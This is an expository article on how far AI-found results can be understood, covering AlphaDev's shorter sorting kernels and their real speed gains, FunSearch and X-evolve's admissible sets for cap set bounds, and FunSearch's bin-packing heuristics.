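AlphaDev's sorting kernels are short enough to read line by line, so programmers could work out why they need fewer instructions and look for better kernels. Google DeepMind (2023) announced the result as "a faster algorithm for sorting". "Faster" could mean that a kernel has fewer instructions, that it takes less time to run, or that programs using it sort large arrays in less time. The evidence is strong for the first, mixed for the second and weak for the third.

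### The swap move

The human benchmarks are *sorting networks*, fixed sequences of compare-and-swap steps that each put two values in order. On Intel and AMD processors, one step takes four instructions. The first copies a value to a spare register, one of the processor's few built-in storage places. The second compares the two values. The last two are conditional moves, which overwrite a register only if the comparison had a particular result.

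The smallest network for three values has three steps, or 12 instructions. Loading the values from memory and storing them back takes six more, for a total of 18. The smallest networks for four and five values have five and nine steps, for totals of 28 and 46 instructions. AlphaDev's kernels for three, four and five values have 17, 28 and 42.

Call the three values A, B and C. The network first orders B and C, then A and C, and finally A and B. Written in terms of the values after the first step, the results are

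- smallest: min(A, B, C)
- middle: max(min(A, C), B)
- largest: max(A, C)

After the first step, B is never larger than C, so min(A, B, C) equals min(A, B). Mankowitz and colleagues call this shortcut the AlphaDev *swap move*.

Their supplement lists a 17-instruction kernel that uses it. The table traces the values 9, 8 and 7 through the kernel's first twelve instructions, where a, b, c and t are the four registers.

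| Step | Instruction | a | b | c | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load the second value into t | | | | 8 |
| 2 | Load the third value into b | | 7 | | 8 |
| 3 | Load the third value into c | | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | Compare c with t | | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | If c was at least t, copy t into b | | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 | If c was less than t, copy t into c | | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | Copy c into t | | 7 | 8 | 8 |
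| 8 | Load the first value into a | 9 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | Compare t with a | 9 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | If t was at least a, copy a into t | 9 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 11 | If t was less than a, copy a into c | 9 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| 12 | Store c as the third value | 9 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

At this point t contains min(A, C), which is 8, and a still contains the original A, which is 9. The ordinary network now copies t into a, because its last compare-and-swap needs two copies of min(A, C). AlphaDev's kernel skips this step and compares the original A with B.

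| Remaining instruction | Ordinary network | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| Copy t into a | a = 8 | left out, a = 9 |
| Compare a with b | 8 and 7 | 9 and 7 |
| If a was at most b, copy b into t | t stays 8 | t stays 8 |
| If a was greater than b, copy b into a | a = 7 | a = 7 |
| Store t as the second value | 8 | 8 |
| Store a as the first value | 7 | 7 |

Both versions return 7, 8, 9. They compare different numbers only when A is larger than C, as it is here. Since C is at least as large as B, both versions then put B first and C second.

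The shortcut depends on the earlier step, which puts B and C in order. Without that step, if A = 2, B = 3 and C = 1, min(A, B) would be 2 and the kernel would lose the 1. Mankowitz and colleagues point out that the same arrangement of steps occurs in networks of various sizes, where the same argument applies. Five days after the Nature paper, *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* (Justine, 2023), a web page by a C library author, explained the kernel to other programmers.

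### The copy move

The *copy move* comes from a sorting network for eight values. Three of its compare-and-swap steps take the values A, B, C and D, and the second of their four outputs is max(B, min(A, C, D)). Earlier steps guarantee that D is at least min(A, C), so D cannot lower the minimum, and max(B, min(A, C)) gives the same result with one fewer instruction.

For example, if A, B, C and D are 5, 2, 3 and 4, both formulas give 3 as the second result. If D were 1, which the earlier steps rule out, the original formula would give 2 and the shortened one 3. The kernel would then return 1, 3, 3, 5 and lose the 2.

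A variant of AlphaDev saved three instructions for sorting six values, two for seven and one for eight. Either move can be checked with a line of reasoning about minimums and maximums, without running the kernel.

### Whether a shorter kernel exists

Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three values. Neri gave two counterexamples in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (July 2023).

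The first program has 14 instructions and contains a loop. It puts the first two values in order and compares the larger one with the third. If the third is smaller, the program swaps them and goes back to the start of the loop. For the input 9, 8, 7, it goes through the loop twice and executes 20 instructions. The program is shorter than AlphaDev's, but it executes more instructions on this input.

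Neri's second counterexample has 15 instructions and no loop. It makes all three comparisons first and combines the results into a single number, which it uses to look up the correct position for each value in a small table. The table has 3 × 8 = 24 entries, three for each of the eight combinations of results, including two combinations that cannot occur. The program uses arithmetic and table lookups, neither of which appears in AlphaDev's published kernels for three values.

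The counterexamples disprove the claim as worded, but not the narrower claim about kernels that only copy, compare and conditionally move values. Ullrich and Hack confirmed the narrower claim by exhaustive search in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (2024). They left out the loads and stores, since every kernel needs them, and found that the shortest kernels for three values have 11 instructions. Adding the six loads and stores gives 17 instructions, the same as AlphaDev's kernel.

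Their program builds kernels one instruction at a time and keeps track of what the registers would contain for all six possible orders of the input. In the ordinary network, the first compare-and-swap reduces these six orders to three, the second to two and the third to one. The search can discard a partial kernel in several cases:

- It has overwritten one of the input values everywhere.
- For at least one of the orders, too few instructions remain to finish sorting.
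- Another partial kernel of no greater length leaves the registers in the same state for every order.

Ullrich and Hack found 5,602 shortest kernels for sorting three values. Many are the same program with the instructions reordered or the registers renamed, and together they use only 23 combinations of instruction types.

For four values, they spent two weeks searching all kernels of length 19 and found none that works. The minimum is therefore 20, the length of the ordinary network. Adding eight loads and stores gives 28, the length of the human benchmark, so AlphaDev could not have beaten it with these instructions. Mankowitz and colleagues had considered such a proof infeasible.

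The number 5,602 may be too high, because Ullrich and Hack tested their kernels only on the six orders of three different values. They argued that this is enough, but a kernel can pass all six tests and still fail on ties. The minimum still holds, because every correct kernel must pass these tests, and AlphaDev's kernel reaches the minimum and also handles ties.

The same work shows that finding these kernels takes little computing power once people build enough knowledge of sorting into the search. On an ordinary computer, the fastest version of the program found a kernel for three values in a tenth of a second, one for four in 2.4 seconds and one for five in 11 minutes. AlphaDev, running on Google's specialised chips, took 6 minutes, 30 minutes and about 17 hours respectively. The program is this fast partly because it discards partial kernels that merely look unpromising, so these runs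 do not prove that a kernel is as short as possible.

### How fast a kernel runs by itself

Neri also published an ordinary C++ routine for sorting three values, which he thought others had very likely written before. It carries out the three steps of the network without any shortcut, and current compilers turn it into 18 instructions. In his tests it ran faster than AlphaDev's 17-instruction version.

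His test program draws 32,768 cases at random from the 13 possible orderings of three values, including ties, and measures how long each routine takes to sort them all. He compiled it with clang 15, a widely used compiler, at the high optimisation level -O3. The ordinary routine took 260,922 nanoseconds and AlphaDev's took 272,347. Subtracting the 75,740 nanoseconds spent going through the list of cases leaves 185,182 and 196,607, so AlphaDev's routine took about 6% longer. The difference is a third of a nanosecond per sort, or roughly one tick of a 3 GHz processor's clock.

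One run on an online server is weak evidence for such a small difference. The ordinary routine was also faster in Neri's other runs. On the same server, AlphaDev's kernel took 24% longer when compiled with gcc, another compiler. On two other machines, it took between 7% and 29% longer, depending on the processor and the compiler.

In the same runs, the measured time also depended on factors other than the kernel. With overhead subtracted, AlphaDev's kernel took 36,581 nanoseconds on the Intel machine when Neri compiled the test program with clang, and 26,856 with gcc. The kernel's 17 instructions are the same with both compilers, so the gap must come from the surrounding code or from variation between runs. It is larger than the gap between AlphaDev's kernel and the ordinary routine with either compiler.

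Ullrich and Hack timed all 5,602 of their kernels alongside AlphaDev's, Neri's and several handwritten ones. They tested each kernel both by itself on random lists of three numbers and inside quicksort and mergesort, two standard methods for sorting longer lists.

| Kernel for three values | By itself | In quicksort | In mergesort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest of the 5,602 | 5.8 ms | 759 ms | 1,223 ms |
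| Handwritten, using the C++ swap function | 6.6 ms | 778 ms | 1,318 ms |
| AlphaDev | 6.7 ms | 787 ms | 1,297 ms |
| Neri's best for each test | 7.1 ms | 776 ms | 1,220 ms |
| Slowest of the 5,602 | 10.9 ms | 982 ms | 1,595 ms |
| Handwritten, with if-statements | 27.7 ms | 829 ms | 1,362 ms |

None of these kernels is the fastest in every test. In the first column, AlphaDev's kernel and Neri's ordinary routine rank in the reverse of the order Neri found, again about 6% apart. Inside quicksort and mergesort, Neri's entry is ahead of AlphaDev's, and the instruction counts for these two tests match his 15-instruction program with the lookup table.

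The 5,602 kernels all have the same number of instructions, but the slowest took almost twice as long as the fastest when run by itself. A modern processor works on several instructions at once unless one needs another's result, so kernels of equal length can involve different amounts of waiting. AlphaDev's kernel ranked 1,494th when run by itself and 1,129th in quicksort, so it is faster than most but far from the fastest. The fastest kernel's lead is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the shortest of thousands of measured times tends to be short partly by chance.

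Mankowitz and colleagues reported an almost perfect correlation between length and running time for kernels of this type. Length is a good guide when kernels differ by several instructions, but it cannot separate kernels of the same length. For routines that sort *up to* a given number of values, which need branches to handle different input sizes, the correlation was 0.65 for three values, about zero for four and −0.68 for five. The team therefore optimised these routines directly for running time. In a separate task from a programming competition, AlphaDev's solution took 12% less time than the human one, although it had 29 instructions and the human one had 13.

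The choice of instructions can also matter more than their number. Processors have instructions that return the smaller or larger of two values, and with these a compare-and-swap takes three instructions instead of four. The ordinary network for three values then needs nine, not counting loads and stores, and Ullrich and Hack's program found a kernel with eight. That kernel took 4.57 milliseconds and the ordinary network took 5.29, both faster than the best kernel with conditional moves, which took 5.80.

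The swap move also explains the missing ninth instruction. If B ≤ C, then min(min(A, C), B) equals min(A, B), whichever instructions the processor uses. Someone who understood the move in AlphaDev's kernel could have removed the instruction here without a search.

### Speed in the C++ library and in larger sorts

A program that sorts a large array usually divides it into smaller and smaller pieces and sorts the smallest ones with a kernel. Mankowitz and colleagues therefore proposed their kernels for libc++, the C++ standard library of the open-source compiler project LLVM. They translated the assembly code into C++ and, for five values, used a 43-instruction kernel instead of the shortest one because it produced more efficient C++. They submitted the change for review in 2022, and LLVM added it to the library, the first change to these routines in over a decade.

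In the library's benchmarks, the new routine for five values took 59% to 79% less time than the old one, depending on the processor and the type of number. For arrays of 262,144 values, little of this gain remained.

| Processor | 32-bit whole numbers | 64-bit whole numbers | Floating-point numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Skylake | −0.97% | −1.27% | +1.22% |
| ARMv8 | −1.69% | −0.48% | −1.55% |
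| AMD Zen 2 | no significant change | −2.78% | −0.80% |

Sorting floating-point numbers became slightly slower on the Intel processor. The kernels do only a small part of the work of sorting a large array, so even a kernel that runs three times as fast makes little difference overall.

Most of the gain for short lists cannot come from AlphaDev's shorter code either. The routine for four values took 57% to 75% less time, although AlphaDev's kernel for it has as many instructions as the human benchmark. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the swap move and partly to code without branches. A branch is a point where the program continues in one of two ways depending on a comparison. The processor predicts the outcome and starts work before the comparison is finished. If the prediction is wrong, as it often is with random data, the processor has to discard that work. Conditional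 moves avoid the problem because the processor executes the same instructions whatever the outcome.

Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues had already worked this out in 2015. *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* replaced insertion sort, quicksort's usual routine for short lists, with sorting networks. They showed that counting operations would not predict any advantage. By their formulas, quicksort with networks makes about 2.5% more comparisons on 10,000 values than quicksort with no special routine for short lists. Networks written with ordinary if-statements were no faster than insertion sort, but those written with conditional moves sorted short lists more than three times as fast.

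Codish and colleagues then measured quicksort on lists of 10,000 values. Insertion sort reduced the running time by 2% to 12%, and branch-free networks reduced it by 7% to 23%, compared with having practically no special routine for short lists. AlphaDev's kernels use the same kind of branch-free code and occasionally save an instruction. The DeepMind team got them accepted into a widely used library, which brought an idea at least seven years old to many more programs.

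Ullrich and Hack's quicksort test shows roughly how much the individual kernel matters. With AlphaDev's kernel, quicksort took 5% less time than with the handwritten routine that uses if-statements, but 1% more than with the one that uses the C++ swap function. For mergesort, AlphaDev's kernel was about 2% faster than the swap routine.

In *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's*, Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025) report a much larger gain. Their quicksort with AlphaDev's kernels was 1.5 times as fast as classical quicksort on arrays that were already in order. Most of this advantage may have little to do with AlphaDev, because any good routine for short lists speeds up a sort that lacks one. Their baseline merge sort, for instance, has no such routine and divides the array down to single elements. They ran the tests on only one machine. They also did not try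 an ordinary sorting network or insertion sort in place of AlphaDev's kernels, so their results cannot show how much of the gain depends on AlphaDev's code.

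## Cap sets: finding a symmetry by reading the program

FunSearch's developers found a symmetry in one of its programs and used it to search for much larger sets than before. The program builds admissible sets, which mathematicians use to estimate how quickly the largest cap set grows with the number of dimensions.

### How fast cap sets grow

The largest cap set in n dimensions has roughly Cⁿ points, where C is an unknown constant. More precisely, the nth root of its size approaches C as n grows.

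Every known cap set gives a lower bound on C. If we join the coordinates of each point in one cap set to those of each point in another, we get a larger cap set. The dimensions add and the sizes multiply. Repeating this with the one-dimensional cap set {0, 1} gives 2ⁿ points in n dimensions, so C is at least 2. The largest cap set in six dimensions has 112 points, so C is at least the sixth root of 112, or about 2.1955. Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt proved in 2017 that C is at most about 2.756.

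FunSearch's 512 points in eight dimensions do not improve the lower bound, since the eighth root of 512 is only 2.181. To exceed 2.1955, mathematicians combine small cap sets in a more elaborate way. Robert Calderbank and Peter Fishburn reached 2.210147 in 1994, and Yves Edel reached 2.217389 in 2004. No one improved on this until Tyrrell (2022), in *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets*, raised the bound to 2.218021.

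### From an admissible set to a large cap set

The construction starts with three cap sets in six dimensions: A₀ with 12 points, and A₁ and A₂ with 112 points each. A₀ shares no points with A₁ or A₂. No line has two points in A₀ and the third in A₁ or A₂, and no line has one point in each of the three sets.

An admissible set is a list of vectors that specify how to combine them. Each vector is a row of 0s, 1s and 2s, which stand for A₀, A₁ and A₂. The vector (1, 0, 2), for example, stands for all points in 18 dimensions whose first six coordinates form a point of A₁, the next six a point of A₀ and the last six a point of A₂. There are 112 × 12 × 112 = 150,528 such points. The final cap set contains the points from all the vectors.

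Points from different vectors could still lie on a line. The admissible sets used here prevent this with two conditions:

- All vectors have the same number of nonzero entries, and no two vectors have them in the same positions.
- For any three vectors, there is a position where their entries are 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2 or 0, 1, 2, in some order.

Suppose three points from three different vectors lie on a line. Their coordinates must then add up to zero mod 3 in every block of six. But the second condition guarantees a block where either two of the points come from A₀ and the third from another set, or the points come from all three sets, and the sum cannot be zero there. If exactly two of the points come from the same vector, the first condition guarantees a position where that vector has a 0 and the other does not, so the sum again cannot be zero in that block. If all three come from one vector,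 they belong to an ordinary product of cap sets, which contains no line.

The simplest admissible sets have one zero in each vector, with 1s before it and 2s after it. For three positions, the vectors are (0, 2, 2), (1, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0). For ten positions, there are ten vectors, each giving 12 × 112⁹ points. Together they give 7% more than the 112¹⁰ points that ordinary multiplication gives.

A *full* admissible set, written I(n, w), has a vector for every way of choosing w nonzero positions out of n. Tyrrell used two of them in succession. Applying I(6, 5) to the three original sets produces three new ones in 36 dimensions, one with 6 × 12 × 112⁵ points and two with 112⁶. Applying I(11, 7), which has 330 vectors, to these gives

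330 × (6 × 12 × 112⁵)⁴ × (112⁶)⁷

points in 396 dimensions. The 396th root of this number is 2.217981. Tyrrell then used a similar construction to combine admissible sets with each other, which raised the bound to 2.218021.

The difficult part is finding a set such as I(11, 7). Each of its 330 vectors has seven nonzero entries, and each of these can be 1 or 2, so there are 2,310 binary choices. Tyrrell used a SAT solver, but had to add guesses about the solution before the solver could finish in a reasonable time. One guess was that the first two nonzero entries of every vector differ. He based these guesses partly on smaller admissible sets, and some that he tried left the problem with no solution.

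### The symmetry in the code

FunSearch builds admissible sets with the same greedy procedure it uses for cap sets. It found a full I(12, 7), with 792 vectors, which raised the lower bound on C to 2.2184. According to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, 60% of the runs found a full set, so this search was much easier than the one for 512 points in eight dimensions.

The priority function goes through the 12 entries of a vector. It changes the vector's score according to the current entry, the entry four positions earlier and the entry eight positions earlier. In Python, counting back past the first position continues from the end. With the positions numbered from 0 to 11, the function therefore compares entry 1 with entries 9 and 5. This divides the positions into four groups:

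{0, 4, 8}, {1, 5, 9}, {2, 6, 10} and {3, 7, 11}

The size of each change depends only on the position's remainder after division by 4, and all positions in a group share that remainder. Rotating the three entries within a group therefore leaves the score unchanged.

The remainders in the code led the team to check whether the finished admissible set had the same symmetry, as Alexander Novikov, one of the developers, recalls in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' recollections by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026). The symmetry was not guaranteed, because the greedy procedure considers vectors with equal scores one after another. It could accept a vector and then reject a rotated version that conflicts with vectors already in the set.

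The set turned out to be symmetric. Rotating the entries of any vector in the set within any of the four groups, independently of the others, always gives a vector in the set. The researchers guessed that larger sets with this symmetry also existed and changed FunSearch's input so that it searched only for those.

The symmetry may have appeared in the code because FunSearch tends to find short programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues point out that symmetric solutions are rare but take less information to describe. They also suggest that a language model trained on human code tends to write code that resembles it, which makes the programs easier for people to read.

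### How the symmetry shrinks the search

A set of vectors with six positions and three nonzero entries each is small enough to work through by hand. A full I(6, 3) has 20 vectors, and each nonzero entry has two possible values. Without symmetry, there are 2⁶⁰ candidates, or about a billion billion.

If we divide the positions into two groups of three and require the set to be symmetric, choosing one vector also determines all its rotations, so the 20 vectors form only four families.

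| Nonzero entries in the two groups | Vectors in the family | Example | Possible choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 1 | 111 000 | 2 |
| 2 and 1 | 9 | 012 001 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 9 | 001 012 | 4 |
| 0 and 3 | 1 | 000 111 | 2 |

The conditions for admissible sets also require any group with three nonzero entries to be 111 or 222. If it were 112, the set would also contain the rotated version 211, which has its nonzero entries in the same positions, and the conditions forbid that.

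A group with two nonzero entries must contain a 1 and a 2. If it were 011, the set would also contain the vectors with 101 and 110 in that group and the same entries elsewhere. The three vectors would have the entries 0, 1 and 1 in each position of the group and equal entries in every other position, so no position would satisfy the second condition.

This leaves 2 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 64 candidates. Comparing the possible triples of families shows that all 64 are admissible sets. For I(12, 7), the same reasoning reduces 5,544 two-way choices to 136.

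The saving matters even more for larger sets. About 45 billion vectors have 24 positions and 17 nonzero entries. In a symmetric set, each group of three positions has only seven possible patterns up to rotation: 000, 001, 002, 012, 021, 111 and 222. With eight groups, that leaves at most 7⁸ combinations, fewer than 5.8 million.

With this restriction, FunSearch found a full I(15, 10), with 3,003 vectors, which gives a bound of 2.219486. It also found a partial set, A(24, 17), whose vectors each have 24 positions and 17 nonzero entries. This set has 237,984 of the 346,104 vectors in a full one and raises the bound to 2.2202. Tyrrell had not expected a computer search for more admissible sets to improve the bound significantly. FunSearch improved on his result by 0.0022, the largest gain in 20 years, but closed only about 0.4% of the gap to the upper bound.

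Like Tyrrell's guesses, the symmetry makes the search manageable by excluding most candidates. It can also exclude better solutions, as can the symmetric search for matrix schemes. Nobody has proved that the largest admissible sets are symmetric.

### What the 512-point program revealed

Before FunSearch, the largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points and was built by combining smaller cap sets in a complicated way. FunSearch found one with 512 points without any instructions for combining cap sets.

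Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that a point's priority depends on whether the same value appears in positions i and −i, where −i counts from the end. The positions are numbered from 0 to 7, so the program compares position 1 with 7, 2 with 6, and 3 with 5. The researchers call these matches reflections, and used them to simplify the program by hand into an explicit construction of the 512 points. Some properties of the construction resemble those of the Hill cap, the 112-point cap set in six dimensions.

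The explicit construction makes the set easier to describe and to compare with a known one. Ellenberg, who worked on FunSearch with DeepMind, said of its solutions, "When I study them, I learn something." But the rules for choosing the points do not by themselves show why no three points lie on a line. That still requires checking every pair of points.

The philosophers Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, regard the cap set result as the product of a refined form of brute-force search, which generates candidates and tests them. They point out that the result has a simple logical form, since it states only that an object with a checkable property exists. A long enough search will confirm any true statement of this form.

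Novikov's account partly supports this view. He says that the language models had no advanced knowledge of the problem and attributes the discoveries to gradual improvement of the code. However, the researchers went beyond brute force to get from I(12, 7) to A(24, 17). They read a program, made a guess about larger sets that nobody had seen, and changed the search to fit that guess. FunSearch then found those sets by the same generate-and-test method as before.

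### X-evolve's larger set

X-evolve, a system from the University of Science and Technology of China and its partners, searched the space that FunSearch's developers had narrowed. Zhai, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain in *X-evolve* that the language model writes a program with several alternatives at marked places. A separate search then tries combinations of them without calling the model again. The program that produced the largest admissible set allowed about 10¹⁵ combinations. X-evolve typically needed fewer than 20,000 model calls, whereas FunSearch used around a million.

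The new set, A(27, 19), has 1,270,863 vectors and gives a bound of 2.2203. The table compares it with earlier sets, and the third column gives each set's number of vectors as a share of a full set.

| Admissible set | Vectors | Share of full set | Lower bound on C | Found with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I(11, 7) | 330 | 100% | 2.2180 | SAT solver |
| I(12, 7) | 792 | 100% | 2.2184 | FunSearch |
| I(15, 10) | 3,003 | 100% | 2.2195 | FunSearch |
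| A(21, 15) | 43,650 | 80% | 2.2200 | X-evolve |
| A(24, 17) | 237,984 | 69% | 2.2202 | FunSearch |
| A(27, 19) | 1,270,863 | 57% | 2.2203 | X-evolve |

The gains in the bound shrink as the sets grow. The last step added more than a million vectors but raised the bound by only 0.0001. The sets are also further from full size. This suggests that the search is becoming less effective, although nobody knows how large these partial sets can be.

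Zhai and colleagues also told the language model, as a hint in their cap set prompt, that the score depends on relationships between an entry, its mirror image and entries a fixed distance away. FunSearch's developers had noticed the mirror image in the 512-point program, and this kind of fixed-distance comparison had revealed the symmetry in the other program.

The hint makes it hard to compare the two systems. X-evolve found a 512-point cap set in three of five runs, while FunSearch did so in four of 140. A better search method may explain some of the difference, but the prompt also pointed the model towards useful features. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) adds that any model trained after FunSearch's publication may have seen the record-breaking program in its training data.

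### What people have proved since

No published proof or conceptual account appears to explain why symmetric admissible sets can be so large, or why the best known one with 24 positions has 237,984 vectors. The symmetry narrows the search, but a computer still has to find each set. But mathematicians have proved results about the limits of admissible sets and about cap sets in general.

Tyrrell showed that this method, applied to the six-dimensional sets A₀, A₁ and A₂, cannot give a bound above the sixth root of 12 + 112 = 124, or about 2.2331. He conjectured that full admissible sets exist for every number of positions and nonzero entries. If so, the method could get arbitrarily close to this limit.

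Pebody (2024), in *Admissible sets do not exist for all parameters*, disproved the conjecture for vectors with four nonzero entries. A vector's type is the order of its 1s and 2s, so (1, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1) has type 1221. There are only 16 possible types. By Ramsey's theorem, a large enough structure must contain a regular part, so any sufficiently large full set would contain six positions for which the 15 vectors whose nonzero entries all lie in those positions have the same type. These vectors would form an I(6, 4) with a single type, which Pebody notes does not exist.

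Pebody also concludes that only finitely many full sets exist outside a few known families. This does not rule out bounds close to 2.2331, because partial sets could still be large enough.

Tyrrell also asked, in the conference collection *Problems from BCC30* (2024), whether every cap set can be beaten in a higher dimension. Hametner and Tyrrell show that every one can in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (2026). From any cap set with s points in n dimensions, they construct two cap sets in 2n dimensions with s² points each. Neither contains the origin, and no point of one is the negative of a point of the other. These sets can therefore serve as A₁ and A₂, with the origin alone as A₀.

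The simple admissible set with one zero per vector and r positions then gives r × s²⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾ points. Ordinary multiplication gives s²ʳ, so the new cap set is larger when r exceeds s². This proves that no single cap set can give the exact value of C. The proof requires no search, but the improvement it guarantees may be tiny.

In *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, Lu (2026) claims a much larger improvement, with a lower bound of 2.2292. Lu also reports that Naslund had already announced 2.22175. Both would exceed X-evolve's 2.2203.

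Lu starts with a known collection of 352 subsets of a 14-element set. For any three different subsets in it, some element belongs to exactly two of them. This property works much like the second condition for admissible sets, because it identifies a position where three points cannot add up to zero. Lu links many such subsets into longer sequences and uses the sequences to combine smaller pieces. Some of these pieces may contain lines, which the older method did not allow.

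The proof combines a written argument with a finite computer check in whole numbers. It appears in a recent preprint by an independent researcher, so other mathematicians still need to examine it. If the proof is correct, it improves on X-evolve's bound by about 0.009, roughly four times FunSearch's gain over Tyrrell, without using the symmetry from FunSearch's code.

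## Bin packing: readable code that experts could not readily explain

FunSearch also produced short Python programs for packing items into bins, and its developers described its programs as easy to interpret. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) tested that description on the two best packing programs. They reduced one to a simple rule by reading the code. The other computes its scores in three lines, but they had to run experiments to find out what it does. They then designed a rule with two adjustable numbers that packs slightly better than either program.

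### The problem and the standard rules

Bin packing is the problem of fitting items of various sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and the packer must place each one before seeing the next and cannot move it later. This problem arises when computing clusters assign incoming jobs to machines.

Three standard rules open a new bin only when the item fits into none of the bins already in use. They differ in which of those bins they choose:

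- *First Fit* takes the earliest bin with enough room.
- *Best Fit* takes the fullest bin with enough room, which leaves the smallest gap.
- *Worst Fit* takes the emptiest.

Here FunSearch's priority function scores each bin using its free space and the item's size. The item goes into the bin with the highest score, or the earliest such bin if several tie. Empty bins are always among the candidates, so an evolved program can open a new bin even when the item would fit into an old one. The search started from Best Fit.

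Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested the results on two kinds of data. In the OR sets, which follow a public collection of test problems, bins have a capacity of 150 and item sizes are random whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely. In the Weibull sets, bins have a capacity of 100 and item sizes cluster around 40. The table shows how many more bins each method used than a lower bound, which no packing can beat even with all the items known in advance.

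| Test set | Items | Best Fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 120 | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 250 | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 500 | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 1,000 | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull | 5,000 | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull | 10,000 | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull | 100,000 | 3.79% | 0.03% |

Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable", by which they meant clearly easier to read and understand than a list of numbers. They also noticed that several of the packing programs use the fullest bin only if the item fits very tightly, and otherwise usually choose a bin that will have more space left. Before publishing the code, they removed unused lines, renamed some variables and added comments, so it is slightly more readable than what FunSearch wrote.

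Herrmann and Pallez set a higher standard. They use a definition from a 2016 paper on machine learning, which calls a method interpretable if a person can correctly and efficiently predict its results. For the packing programs, they ask whether anyone could have told from a program's code that it would beat Best Fit.

### c12: eleven branches and one short rule

The best program for the OR sets, which Herrmann and Pallez call c12, is a list of eleven branches. Each assigns a score based on how much space the bin would have left after taking the item.

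| Space left | Score | When c12 chooses such a bin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 | always, if there is one |
| 3 | 3 | if no bin scores higher |
| 4 or 5 | 2 | if no bin scores higher |
| 6 or 7 | 1 | if no bin scores higher |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 | never |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 | never |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 | never |
| 16 to 21 (three branches) | 0.98 | never |
| 22 or more | 0.99 | if no bin would have 7 or less left |

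The code never chooses a bin that scores between 0.9 and 0.98, because an empty bin always scores higher. Even the largest item leaves 50 units free in an empty bin, which gives that bin a score of 0.99. Five of the eleven branches can therefore be removed without changing any decision. The remaining code roughly takes the tightest bin if at most 7 units would be left in it, and otherwise takes the first bin that would have more than 21 left.

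Suppose an item of size 60 arrives when one bin has 75 units free and the next is empty, with all 150 free. Best Fit puts the item in the first bin and leaves 15 units, which is too little space for any later item because the smallest has size 20. c12 scores the first bin 0.97 and the empty one 0.99, so it puts the item in the empty bin.

If the next two items have sizes 73 and 88, c12 puts the 73 into the old bin and the 88 into the new one, leaving 2 units in each. Best Fit has to open a new bin for each item, so it uses three bins where c12 uses two. But if no more items arrive after the 60, Best Fit has used one bin and c12 has used two.

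The upper threshold also makes sense for these sizes. A gap of 20 or 21 units is almost as useless as one of 15, since at most two of the 81 possible sizes fit into it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already given the main reason in their supplement, which is that Best Fit may leave gaps of 18 and 19 that nothing will ever fill.

They illustrated the strategy with another program for the OR sets, which has only five steps. Its last step subtracts the fourth power of the gap from the score of the fullest bin. This penalty is only 16 for a gap of 2, which hardly matters, but 50,625 for a gap of 15. In the example above, the old bin scores −58,125 and the new one −12,500, so this program opens a new bin too.

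Herrmann and Pallez compared c12 with their short version of it on 1,000 random sequences of 500 items. The short version always chooses the tighter of two tight bins, whereas c12 treats some gaps, such as 4 and 5, as equal. Both used 2.0% fewer bins than Best Fit on average. The two versions used the same number of bins on 68.8% of the sequences and never differed by more than one.

For fewer than about 90 items, c12 does worse than Best Fit on average. It keeps bins open for later items that would fill them better, and a short sequence ends before many of those items arrive. Similarly, on the OR sets, FunSearch's advantage over Best Fit is only half a percentage point for 120 items but about two and a half points for 1,000.

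### c14: a score that depends on the neighbouring bin

c14 is the best program for the Weibull sets. For an item of size s, it considers every bin with enough room and calculates the scores in three steps, where b is the bin's free space:

1. Compute (b − 100)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³.
2. Change the sign of the result unless the item would fill the bin exactly.
3. Subtract from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list.

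After step 2, only a bin that the item fills exactly has a positive score. The formula in step 1 almost always gives smaller values for emptier bins, so once the signs change, an empty bin usually has the highest of the negative scores. A program that stopped here would open a new bin for nearly every item without an exact fit.

Step 3 changes this in a way that is hard to follow. In one example, the item has size 40, one bin has 45 units free, another has 70, and a new bin comes after them in the list. The table gives the scores for both orders of the two old bins.

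| Scores | 45 free | 70 free | New bin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step 2, either order | −76.9 | −25.6 | −6.4 | new bin |
| After step 3, bin with 45 free listed first | −76.9 | 51.3 | 19.2 | bin with 70 free |
| After step 3, bin with 70 free listed first | −51.3 | −25.6 | 70.5 | new bin |

Subtracting a large negative score raises the result, so the bin listed after the nearly full one gets a bonus. c14 therefore chooses the bin with 70 units free if that bin comes next, but opens the new bin if that one does, even though the item and the two old bins are the same. There is no apparent packing reason why a bin's neighbour in the list should matter.

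Herrmann and Pallez write that they could no longer interpret the program from its code at this line. But they noticed that an almost empty bin tends to score well after the subtraction, which reminded them of Worst Fit. So they ran c14 on 50,000 items and compared each decision with the one Worst Fit would have made.

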